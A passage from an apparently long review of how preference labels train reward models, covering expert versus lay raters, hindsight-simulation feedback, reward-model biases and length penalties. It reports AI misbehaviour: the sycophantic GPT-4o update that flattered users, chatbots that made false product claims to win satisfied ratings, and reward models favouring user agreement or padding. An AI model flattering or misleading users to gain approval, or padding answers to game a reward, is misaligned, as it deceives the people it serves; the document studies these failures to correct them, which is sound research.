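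Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same language model. They tested the reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one.

| Raters | Pairs collected | Preferred answer longer by | RM-Bench, hard part | RM-Bench, all | JudgeBench |
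|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 8.7% | 67.5% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM degree | 4,918 | 10.6% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 19.4% | 52.2% | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Fluent speakers | 8,063 | 3.6% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The STEM labels did about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter as many pairs, which is reasonable evidence for the value of expertise. The software engineers' labels produced a reward model that did little better than chance when the wrong answer looked better. This probably had more to do with the instructions than with the engineers, who were asked to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, while the benchmark measures only whether the code is correct.

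People chosen for fluency in a language produced the best result on the hard part, and their preferences were the least associated with response length. The groups also differed in their prompts, instructions and contractors, so these differences can't be attributed to expertise alone.

A reward model trained on the general, STEM and code labels together scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, up from 77.1% and 69.7% with the general labels alone. The difference is a fair estimate of what the specialists added, though part of it may come from having more data. The headline improvement of about ten points over earlier reward models is a less informative measure of their contribution, because it also reflects a newer starting model. When Wang and colleagues trained that starting model on the previous HelpSteer dataset, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%.

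Training an assistant with the combined reward model increased its average answer length on one set of test prompts from 1,828 characters to 6,920 and raised its score from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10. But the judge was a version of GPT-4, and an earlier version had shown the strongest length bias of all the judges in Wu and Aji's experiment. An assistant trained with the fluent speakers' reward model scored 8.81 with no increase in length. Specialist labels therefore did not prevent the drift towards long answers that developers worry about with ordinary crowdworkers.

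### Disagreement, audience, cost and shared mistakes

Experts disagree on about a fifth of pairs. As with other raters, what their labels measure depends on whether they disagree about a fact, such as whether rosuvastatin interacts with grapefruit, or about a preference, such as how strongly to warn a patient. Asking for one overall preference mixes these cases together. Xu and colleagues recommend asking instead for narrower judgments of qualities such as accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding.

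Experts may also choose answers that suit other experts. A pharmacist might like an explanation of CYP3A4 that would mean nothing to most people taking statins. Xu and colleagues' experts valued ease of understanding, which suggests that they can keep an ordinary reader in mind, at least when the question calls for a simple answer. But they were still guessing what the reader would find easy, and like any stand-in they could guess wrong. Expertise might even make the guess worse, because people who have known something for years can forget what it was like not to know it.

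Non-experts can cause the opposite problem. When someone asked for a folk tune in a particular text notation, the assistant trained on the combined HelpSteer3 labels added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. A musician who already knew the notation would have had to scroll past these. Wang and colleagues suggest that many general raters were beginners who welcomed such help.

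Cost is a more practical difficulty. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 for each judgment, and their experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on it, so they earned $6.50 to $13 an hour, which few pharmacists would accept. At an assumed $60 an hour, each label would cost $15 to $30, and three labels for every pair in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total.

Hiring more laypeople instead is only a partial solution. In the worked example, a majority vote among laypeople asked about accuracy picks the more accurate answer at most about 75% of the time, however many vote, because they all tend to prefer polished answers. A single expert picks it 86% of the time. Experts are therefore worth paying for mainly on prompts that laypeople can't check. A developer could identify those prompts by giving a small sample to both groups before paying for a full dataset.

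Time may matter as much as qualifications. Xu and colleagues' experts spent around ten times as long on each pair as the experts in Wu and Aji's study. On some questions, a careful layperson with half an hour and a good source might do better than a specialist with two minutes, who may do little more than skim. None of these experiments varied time and expertise separately.

Experts can also share an error. If pharmacists were all trained to warn every statin user off grapefruit, they would unanimously prefer an answer that wrongly includes rosuvastatin, and hiring more of them would only make the label look more certain. Measures of agreement can't detect such an error, and filtering for agreement can make it worse. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. Agreement in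 the final dataset was 0.89, far higher than in the other experiments, but the filter guarantees a high figure. It removes careless raters, but it would also remove a pharmacist who had checked the FDA's list and correctly disagreed with the others.

The best protection is to test experts on questions that already have a verified answer, and to show them the source when they label the rest. Recruiting from neighbouring professions might also help, since a cardiologist and a pharmacist probably learned different rules of thumb. These checks work for facts but are less useful if a whole profession shares a taste, such as a habit of adding warnings that patients don't want, because nobody can look up how many warnings are too many. Many existing datasets also can't be used to study the cases where expertise matters most. HelpSteer3 raters were told to skip any request for medical, legal, financial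 or insurance advice, so they would not have labelled the statin question.

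## Asking users before and after they learn the facts

A pharmacist can judge whether answer B is true, but only the person taking the statin knows what she wanted from the answer. Developers often collect labels from users right after they read an answer, before they can find out whether it was right. In the worked example, a layperson almost always preferred the wrong statin answer before learning the facts and almost never preferred it afterward.

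### What users reward when nobody tells them the facts

Users generally say they want the truth. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, and "factual and informative" averaged 89 out of 100. Chen and colleagues tested whether the answers people then rated highly matched these stated priorities.

The researchers built a text measure for each of seven qualities and checked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more credit to answers that scored well on it. On average, giving a quality one standard deviation more priority added only 0.09 rating points to the credit for the matching measure, which is indistinguishable from zero. Length, which was not in the survey, had the strongest association with ratings of any feature. Lists and headings were associated with ratings about 2 points higher, and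 refusals and AI disclaimers with ratings about 2 points lower.

These results don't show that people are indifferent to truth, because the text measure for factuality only counted numbers and capitalised words, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each AI model, people who prioritised a quality gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others had found strong in it. But those other participants may not have checked the answers either. Readers also perceived longer answers as more factual, so people who want facts could end up favouring longer answers.

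Even so, length and the other features explain little about any single choice. Later in each conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening answers to predict which one participants preferred, and were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. High accuracy was unlikely because two answers from one model are often alike and some raters are inconsistent. A reward model trained on thousands of labels could still learn such a slight tendency.

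Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked 50 randomly chosen conversations from PRISM, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those answers contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

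Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Users would have struggled to notice them without knowing the subject. One who did know it, an expert on Italian comics, caught a model making things up. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that choices like the two they found might help explain why some newer models hallucinate more, but that is a lot to infer from two cases. PRISM participants saw up to four answers to their opening prompt, so someone choosing among four at random would pick the worst a quarter of the time.

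### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI it fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't blame the ratings alone. It also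 says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so an answer that pleased people in the moment could do well both in training and in the test meant to catch problems with training. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

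In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may later discover that advice was bad, but only if something reveals it, so a user wrongly reassured about grapefruit juice might stay satisfied for years.

### Rating an answer after acting on it

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed a way to reveal bad advice before the rating. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and their main test was a shopping chatbot. A shopper has to choose among three products, such as televisions, and has a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper can't. Feedback then works as follows:

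1. The shopper asks the chatbot about the products and reads its answers.
2. The shopper buys a product or leaves without one.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
4. The shopper learns the outcome and only then judges the service.

To produce a preference pair, the shopper consults chatbots in two stores and says which service was more satisfactory. With immediate feedback, the shopper makes this judgment without learning the outcome.

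In training, the language model Llama 3.1 70B both played the shopper and simulated the outcomes, with no people involved. It produced 10,000 comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Liang and colleagues used two levels of hindsight. Partial hindsight gives the shopper limited information about the outcome, as in real life. Oracle hindsight gives the shopper full information, including facts about the products they didn't buy.

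They scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

The table gives results for a shopping chatbot based on Llama 2 7B. Both columns use a scale from −1 to 1.

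| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

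With immediate feedback, simulated shoppers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. At that average, at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution when its listing didn't give a resolution. The satisfaction scale reserved its top mark for clear, accurate and highly helpful information, but this couldn't help shoppers who had no way to tell that the information was false.

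Training on hindsight also had some effect outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, a Llama 3 8B model scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two estimates of an answer's value:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after reading the answer

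hindsight value = expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if the designers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors. But training can still pass those errors on to the chatbot. If a simulator wrongly predicts that grapefruit juice is harmless with simvastatin, users who follow answer B will appear to do well, and the chatbot will learn to give answers like B.

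The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose each step brings a benefit between r_min and r_max, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. If raters see N steps of the future, the error in comparing two answers is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the possible error is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.38 after thirty, out of a maximum total benefit of about 10. A buyer can see at once whether a television has 8K, but harm from a drug interaction might not appear until long after the first glass of juice, and a simulation that stopped after that glass would miss it.

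### The study with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States and assigned each a shopping scenario and a requirement. Half consulted a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained on partial hindsight. They picked questions from a short menu and received answers the researchers had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

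| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots about the same. The gap of 0.05 is well within its standard error of about 0.14. Learning the outcome lowered one chatbot's average rating by more than a point and left the other's unchanged. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, ratings given before the outcome had no significant correlation with true utility.

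Because the same people rated the same conversation twice, this is unusually direct evidence that information changes a user's label. However, the second rating was about long-term satisfaction, so the two questions differed slightly. Some participants may also have lowered their scores because they thought the researchers expected it.

The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, and people in the same scenario with the same chatbot chose from the same prepared answers. The significance tests treated every participant as independent, so p-values as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸ overstate the certainty about how the chatbots would perform with other products. However, the advantage of hindsight training was consistent across the scenarios, which supports the result.

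People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so if a chatbot wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product, the second rating would probably not reveal it. Partial hindsight also fails to reveal bad advice about products that a buyer passed over. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers definitely had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that the $950 one was the only suitable option, and the shopper bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's statement was also false. The shopper got the racks and had no reason to complain, whereas oracle hindsight would have revealed that the cheaper machine had them too.

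### How well a model can stand in for the user

To check their simulated shopper, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people in each of ten scenarios which of two stores they preferred. The simulation agreed with the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten scenarios are too few for much confidence, since a simulation that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching it in all ten. The description of the check doesn't mention participants learning an outcome before they chose, so the check may have tested only immediate preferences, which hindsight is meant to correct.

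*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a much weaker match in another buying task. A simulated buyer based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, predicted people's responses with 61.6% accuracy and did better than chance for 79.2% of users. The researchers considered this good enough for preliminary diagnostics but not for replacing people.

The two results may be compatible, because a majority is easier to predict than an individual. If 62% of people in every scenario preferred the first store, a simulation that always chose the first store would match every majority but only 62% of individuals. A developer who wants one reward model for everyone might accept such a simulation, but it would be little use for learning what the other 38% want once they are informed.

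Errors in the simulated outcomes did less damage in the shopping task than one might expect. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But checking a product's listed features against a requirement is easy. A small model's mistakes could matter much more when it has to predict what grapefruit juice will do to a particular patient, which takes medical knowledge.

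### When people know which answer is false

The shoppers had a reason to care about the truth, because a false answer left them with the wrong product. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested what people choose when they know something is false but have little at stake. In four experiments, 300 American crowdworkers each saw five pairs of ChatGPT answers and chose one answer from each pair.

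In two of the experiments, both answers had the same text, but one showed true statements in bold and underlined and false ones in grey and crossed out. In the other two, the question was about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. The instructions said that one answer admitted this and the other gave false information.

Each comparison also had a version with a follow-up task. After participants chose an answer, the rejected one disappeared, and they had to say whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true. If they were wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds.

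| Choice | Follow-up task | People | Chose the unmarked or false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked or unmarked text | No | 74 | 223 of 370 (60%) |
| Marked or unmarked text | Yes | 75 | 192 of 375 (51%) |
| Admission or false answer | No | 71 | 247 of 355 (70%) |
| Admission or false answer | Yes | 80 | 273 of 400 (68%) |

(One table in the paper swaps the labels for the third experiment, but the text and a later table agree with the figures here.)

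Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues calculated statistical significance as though every choice came from a different person. In the worst case, each person makes the same choice five times, and the effective sample size is a fifth of the number of choices. The preference for false answers would still be significant after correcting for this, but the 60% preference for unmarked text would not.

Participants in the marking experiments saw both versions side by side, so they already knew which sentences were false when they chose the cleaner-looking one. Their choice therefore doesn't show that people want to be deceived. When the follow-up task made the markings useful, the preference for unmarked text largely disappeared.

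The preference for false answers over admissions is harder to explain away. In the version with the follow-up task, participants rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. These ratings count against the possibility that participants thought an answer with some content was better than none, especially about events they hadn't asked about themselves. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare the participants to people who believe in healthy food but choose junk food. Some participants might also have misunderstood the choice.

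No pair in the experiments compared a false answer with one that was both true and informative. For the statin question, this is like comparing answer B with "I don't know", which reveals little about how B would do against answer A. The experiments do show that the worked example leaves out usefulness. Its answers differ only in accuracy and polish, but an informed user may also care whether an answer gives her something she can use.

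Participants also seem not to have absorbed what the researchers told them. People who had kept the marked version classified the test sentence correctly only 74% of the time, although the marking gave the answer, compared with 70% for people with the unmarked version. A designer who shows raters the facts should therefore check that the raters have absorbed them, perhaps with a short quiz before asking for a label.

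Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues suggest that developers could test users on pairs like these and train on labels from those who choose the truth. This might make the labels more accurate. But it would exclude informed people because of what they preferred, so the remaining labels would no longer show what informed users want.

### Four ways to get an informed preference

"Informed preference" can refer to at least four procedures, and they can produce different labels for the same pair.

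| Procedure | What it means for the statin user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her the facts | She reads the FDA's advice and then chooses | She may ignore or distrust it |
| Show her the outcome | She follows an answer, sees what happens and then chooses | A single outcome can mislead |
| Ask her to imagine being informed | She says what she would prefer if she knew the facts | She learns nothing new |
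| Simulate her | A language model predicts her informed choice | The prediction may be wrong |

Projects can combine these approaches. In RLHS, a model simulated both the outcome and the shopper during training, while real people saw outcomes in the human study.

Asking a layperson to imagine being informed takes little effort, but in the worked example it doesn't change her choice. She doesn't know which answer is more accurate, so she still has to rely on her best estimate of accuracy and her taste for polish. She does the same when asked for an ordinary preference, so polish influences her choice just as much. A real person might think harder when asked to imagine being informed, but she still couldn't allow for a drug interaction she had never heard of.

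Simulation can also err in the other direction, by overstating how much people value truth. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues gave ChatGPT each participant's gender, age and education level and had it make the same choices. It preferred the honest admission 71% of the time without the follow-up task and 87% with it, compared with 30% and 32% for the people it was imitating. A developer relying on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that informed users usually prefer the admission.

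Telling people the facts and showing them outcomes differ most when harm is rare. Suppose following answer B harms one user in 1,000 and following answer A harms one in 10,000. If 10,000 raters each see one simulated outcome per answer, only about 11 of them will see a user harmed. The rest will see two good outcomes and choose on other grounds, such as polish, so almost all of them could prefer B even though it is ten times as dangerous. Telling raters the two risks avoids this problem, and showing each rater a summary of many thousands of outcomes would too.

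### Who chooses the facts

Someone has to choose which facts raters learn, and that choice can determine the label. A rater who reads only the FDA's warning about kidney failure may want answer A to include a strong warning, while a rater who also reads that a small glass is probably okay may find the same warning excessive.

People also disagree about what counts as a reliable fact. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis of what 1,500 PRISM participants wanted from AI, 49% asked for truthfulness. Some meant expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. One user asked about COVID vaccine safety and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. A fact sheet would probably not have made that person an informed rater in the designers' sense.

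For questions like the statin one, designers can answer much of this objection by choosing the sources before they see the answers, showing every rater the same material, and publishing it so that others can criticise the selection. The sources may still be wrong. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale traced some false statistics to reputable publications, including Encyclopaedia Britannica. Careful checking is also slow, and at up to 30 minutes a claim, checking one claim in each of 40,000 preference pairs could take 20,000 hours.

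Showing outcomes doesn't fully avoid the problem. Events supply the information, but designers still decide which outcomes to report and when to stop looking. Designers who simulate muscle damage but leave out the pleasure of a glass of juice at breakfast have already decided part of the question.

### Whether information changes what people want

Facts often change only a person's beliefs about how to get what she wants. A simvastatin user wanted to avoid muscle damage all along, and she learns from the FDA's page that answer A serves this aim better, so her earlier label was a mistake by her own standards.

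Learning the facts can also change the user's aims. She might become so worried that she wants warnings in every answer, or so interested in pharmacology that she starts to enjoy a page about CYP3A4. In either case, neither her earlier label nor her later one is a mistake, since she wanted different things at different times. RLHS can't test for this because the researchers assigned the shoppers' requirements. A shopper who found she was happy without 8K would still score −1.

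One reply is that the later preference should count because the person knows more. This is convincing if she changed her mind because of what she learned, but less so if an alarming leaflet left her afraid of a tiny risk. Designers can get some evidence of which happened by asking about her aims before and after. If her aims stay the same but her label changes, the information probably corrected an error. If her aims change too, designers have to decide which version of the user the assistant should serve, and they can't settle that by collecting more labels.

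### Judging advice by its result

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They may also judge a decision by its result, even when the result was luck. Suppose an assistant correctly says that pravastatin doesn't interact with grapefruit juice, and the user later gets muscle pain for an unrelated reason. She may feel the assistant should have warned her, and rate the answer poorly. Training a reward model on enough ratings like hers would make it give higher scores to answers with unnecessary warnings.

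Liang and colleagues don't discuss this bias, and their shopping task mostly avoids it. The chatbot could see the products' features, so buyers were right to blame it for a false claim about 8K. The outcomes of medical, financial and legal advice depend much more on luck. Good and bad luck may cancel out over many labels, but a general tendency to think that trouble was foreseeable would still skew them.

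After the outcome, designers could ask users whether they are happy with how things went and, separately, whether the answer was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time. But raters may not keep the two questions separate. In the driving game with random tunnels, asking people which path reflected better decision-making did not bring their choices any closer to the intended standard. It may be safer to tell users how often people in their position come to harm, without showing them what happened to any one person.

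## What the reward model learns from the labels

A rater can look up a drug interaction or experience the results of bad advice, but a reward model is trained only on the texts and the labels. To test what it has learned, researchers can change one feature of an answer and check whether the score changes. For example, they can add bold headings to a short, correct answer to the statin question, without altering any claim, and score both versions. If the version with headings scores higher, the reward model is rewarding the headings.

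That wouldn't be a fault if people preferred the headings too, so the test also needs human choices on the same pairs. To find the source of the preference, researchers can then check whether raters chose responses with headings more often in the training pairs.

### Five features, one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add more of one feature, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that both answers had the traces that rewriting leaves.

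Each feature had 100 test questions. Most of the vagueness questions came from researchers asking about language technology. The agreement questions all stated an opinion, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, crowdworkers picked the response they preferred or declared a tie. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. The human judgments therefore reflect lay preference for four features and something like expert preference for vagueness, and neither group was asked which response was more accurate.

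The researchers calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Disagreement (the paper calls it miscalibration) is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Disagreement can't be calculated from skew alone. If a reward model picks the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the human majority picks it in 34, they could disagree on anywhere from 26 to 94 pairs.

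The table gives the average skew of four reward models next to people's choices.

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Disagreement averaged 39.4%. It was lowest for structure, at around 15%, because people also liked lists. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%.

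The reward models picked the jargon-filled answer 47.5% of the time, slightly less often than chance, so they didn't favor jargon. But people strongly disliked it, and the reward models failed to learn that. Two judges who chose independently at these rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices were almost no help in predicting which version people would pick.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges, which chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Developers who use such models to label preference pairs could therefore get labels that favor flattery more than human raters' labels would.

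With 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points. The rewrites also changed the answers' content. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol. Making an answer vague removes claims from it, so vagueness isn't strictly a surface feature.

### Where the training pairs lean

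All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, which holds about 77,000 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

They then correlated the features with the choices made on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, which understates the difference because the two correlations have opposite signs.

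Most of the labels in this dataset probably aren't human preferences, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them that way. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report that about 71% of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of AI-generated collections, and only about 9% come from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings. In one Magpie collection of more than 22,000 pairs, no rater had to compare the answers, because a model trained to follow instructions wrote the chosen ones and a base model, trained only to continue text, wrote the rejected ones.

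If instruction-following models write more lists than base models, lists will win in those pairs whether or not anybody likes them. So the 65.5% figure shows where a reward model could have learned to favor structure, but it is very weak evidence of what raters want and no evidence of how they respond to a particular question.

### Teaching a reward model to mark a feature down

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the label the same. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in.

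The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Only two of the five features account for the fall in disagreement, which was 22.7 points for vagueness (95% interval 9.4 to 36.0) and 17.0 for jargon (2.9 to 31.1). The drop of 3.4 points for length and the rises of about four or five points for structure and agreement could easily be due to chance.

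The result for length is unusual. The retrained models chose the longer answer 15 percentage points less often, much closer to the human rate, but they agreed with people on hardly any more pairs. They had apparently learned to penalize length in general without learning to predict when people dislike it.

This may be because the new pairs always attach the feature to the losing answer, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad, when the aim was to teach it that the feature doesn't matter. That helps if the model starts out overvaluing the feature. But it initially valued structure and agreement about as much as people do, or slightly less, so the same training made it value them too little. Moya and colleagues propose a more neutral design, tie training, which adds pairs of answers that are equal in quality and differ only in the irrelevant feature.

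### What newer reward models still get wrong

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models, including the leader on a public ranking, and one older model based on DeBERTa. It used questions with known answers to check whether the models favored some other feature of a response over correctness.

The test for length bias used school maths problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one that was either short (171 words) or padded (477 words). The older model showed the familiar bias towards long answers and did much better when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer models did worse when it was long, because they tended to score short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

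Hedging was a problem for every model. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer carried this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher, although the hedged one is more honest. The correct statin answer, which opens with "I'm not a pharmacist, but", would probably lose points for its hedge too.

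In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models still have this bias. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's suggestion between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. One recent model, from the Allen Institute for AI, favoured the user's answer in 99.6% of cases when the user was right and in 58.3% when the user was wrong.

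Some of these habits are easy to remove. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal representation of each answer, a long list of numbers h. They averaged these lists for verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to get a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer before scoring it:

h(new) = h − (p·h)p

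Removing the directions for length and hedging from the reward models reduced those biases, and the same method reduced the preference for answers in a certain position in most of the models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of the original 70.1%. The method didn't work for agreement, because it made the models favor agreement less when the user was right as well as when the user was wrong. Agreeing is often correct, so the bias overlaps with the useful signal.

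### Why a small bias grows

A reward model that favours long answers slightly may look harmless, but training against its score can turn the slight preference into a rule. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the standard formula for the assistant that training aims at:

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(reward/β)

P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model.

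Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, then with β = 1 the trained assistant writes long ones 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1 it writes them 98% of the time, and even a 51% preference becomes 60%. Best-of-N sampling takes the longer answer every time when the candidates are otherwise equal.

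A reward model can amplify a small bias in human preference labels. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite Singhal and colleagues, who found that the longer answer wins in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data link length to reward much more strongly.

The formula multiplies real differences in quality in the same way, so it doesn't put accuracy at a disadvantage. But an assistant can easily make any answer longer, while it can't learn which statins interact with grapefruit juice just because a correct list would score well. Once padding has made every answer long, length is no longer a sign of knowledge, but the reward model still rewards it.

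Ordinary tests can miss this growth. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, but it leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged. Two reward models with identical accuracy on a test set can therefore produce quite different assistants.

### A length penalty with side effects

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting length bias by subtracting points for length may only replace it with another bias, because length is correlated with other features. Hedging takes words, for instance, so a length penalty also discourages hedging.

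The paper's proof uses a simple case in which a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, and the designers delete the points for length. The effect on accuracy depends on the correlation between length and accuracy in the starting model's answers. With normally distributed features and β = 1, average accuracy falls by half a standard deviation if the correlation is +0.5 and rises by the same amount if it is −0.5. The reward model is the same in both cases and performs the same on any fixed set of test answers, so the designers can find out which case they are in only from the assistant's own output after training.

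In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on a strong reward model's scores, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the assistant | 0.80 | 0.84 |
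| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and neither did the assistant's tendency to give in to the user. Training without a penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear that a shift towards confidence caused the damage. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 0.15. Pressure to be brief also leaves an assistant less room to work out an answer, which could lower accuracy directly. The experiment used a recent Skywork reward model, and Fein and colleagues found that some of these models already marked down long answers on maths problems. The penalty may therefore have been correcting a bias that was already partly gone. The result is a good reason to be wary of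 blunt penalties, but it is weak evidence about what happens when designers match the correction to the size of the bias.

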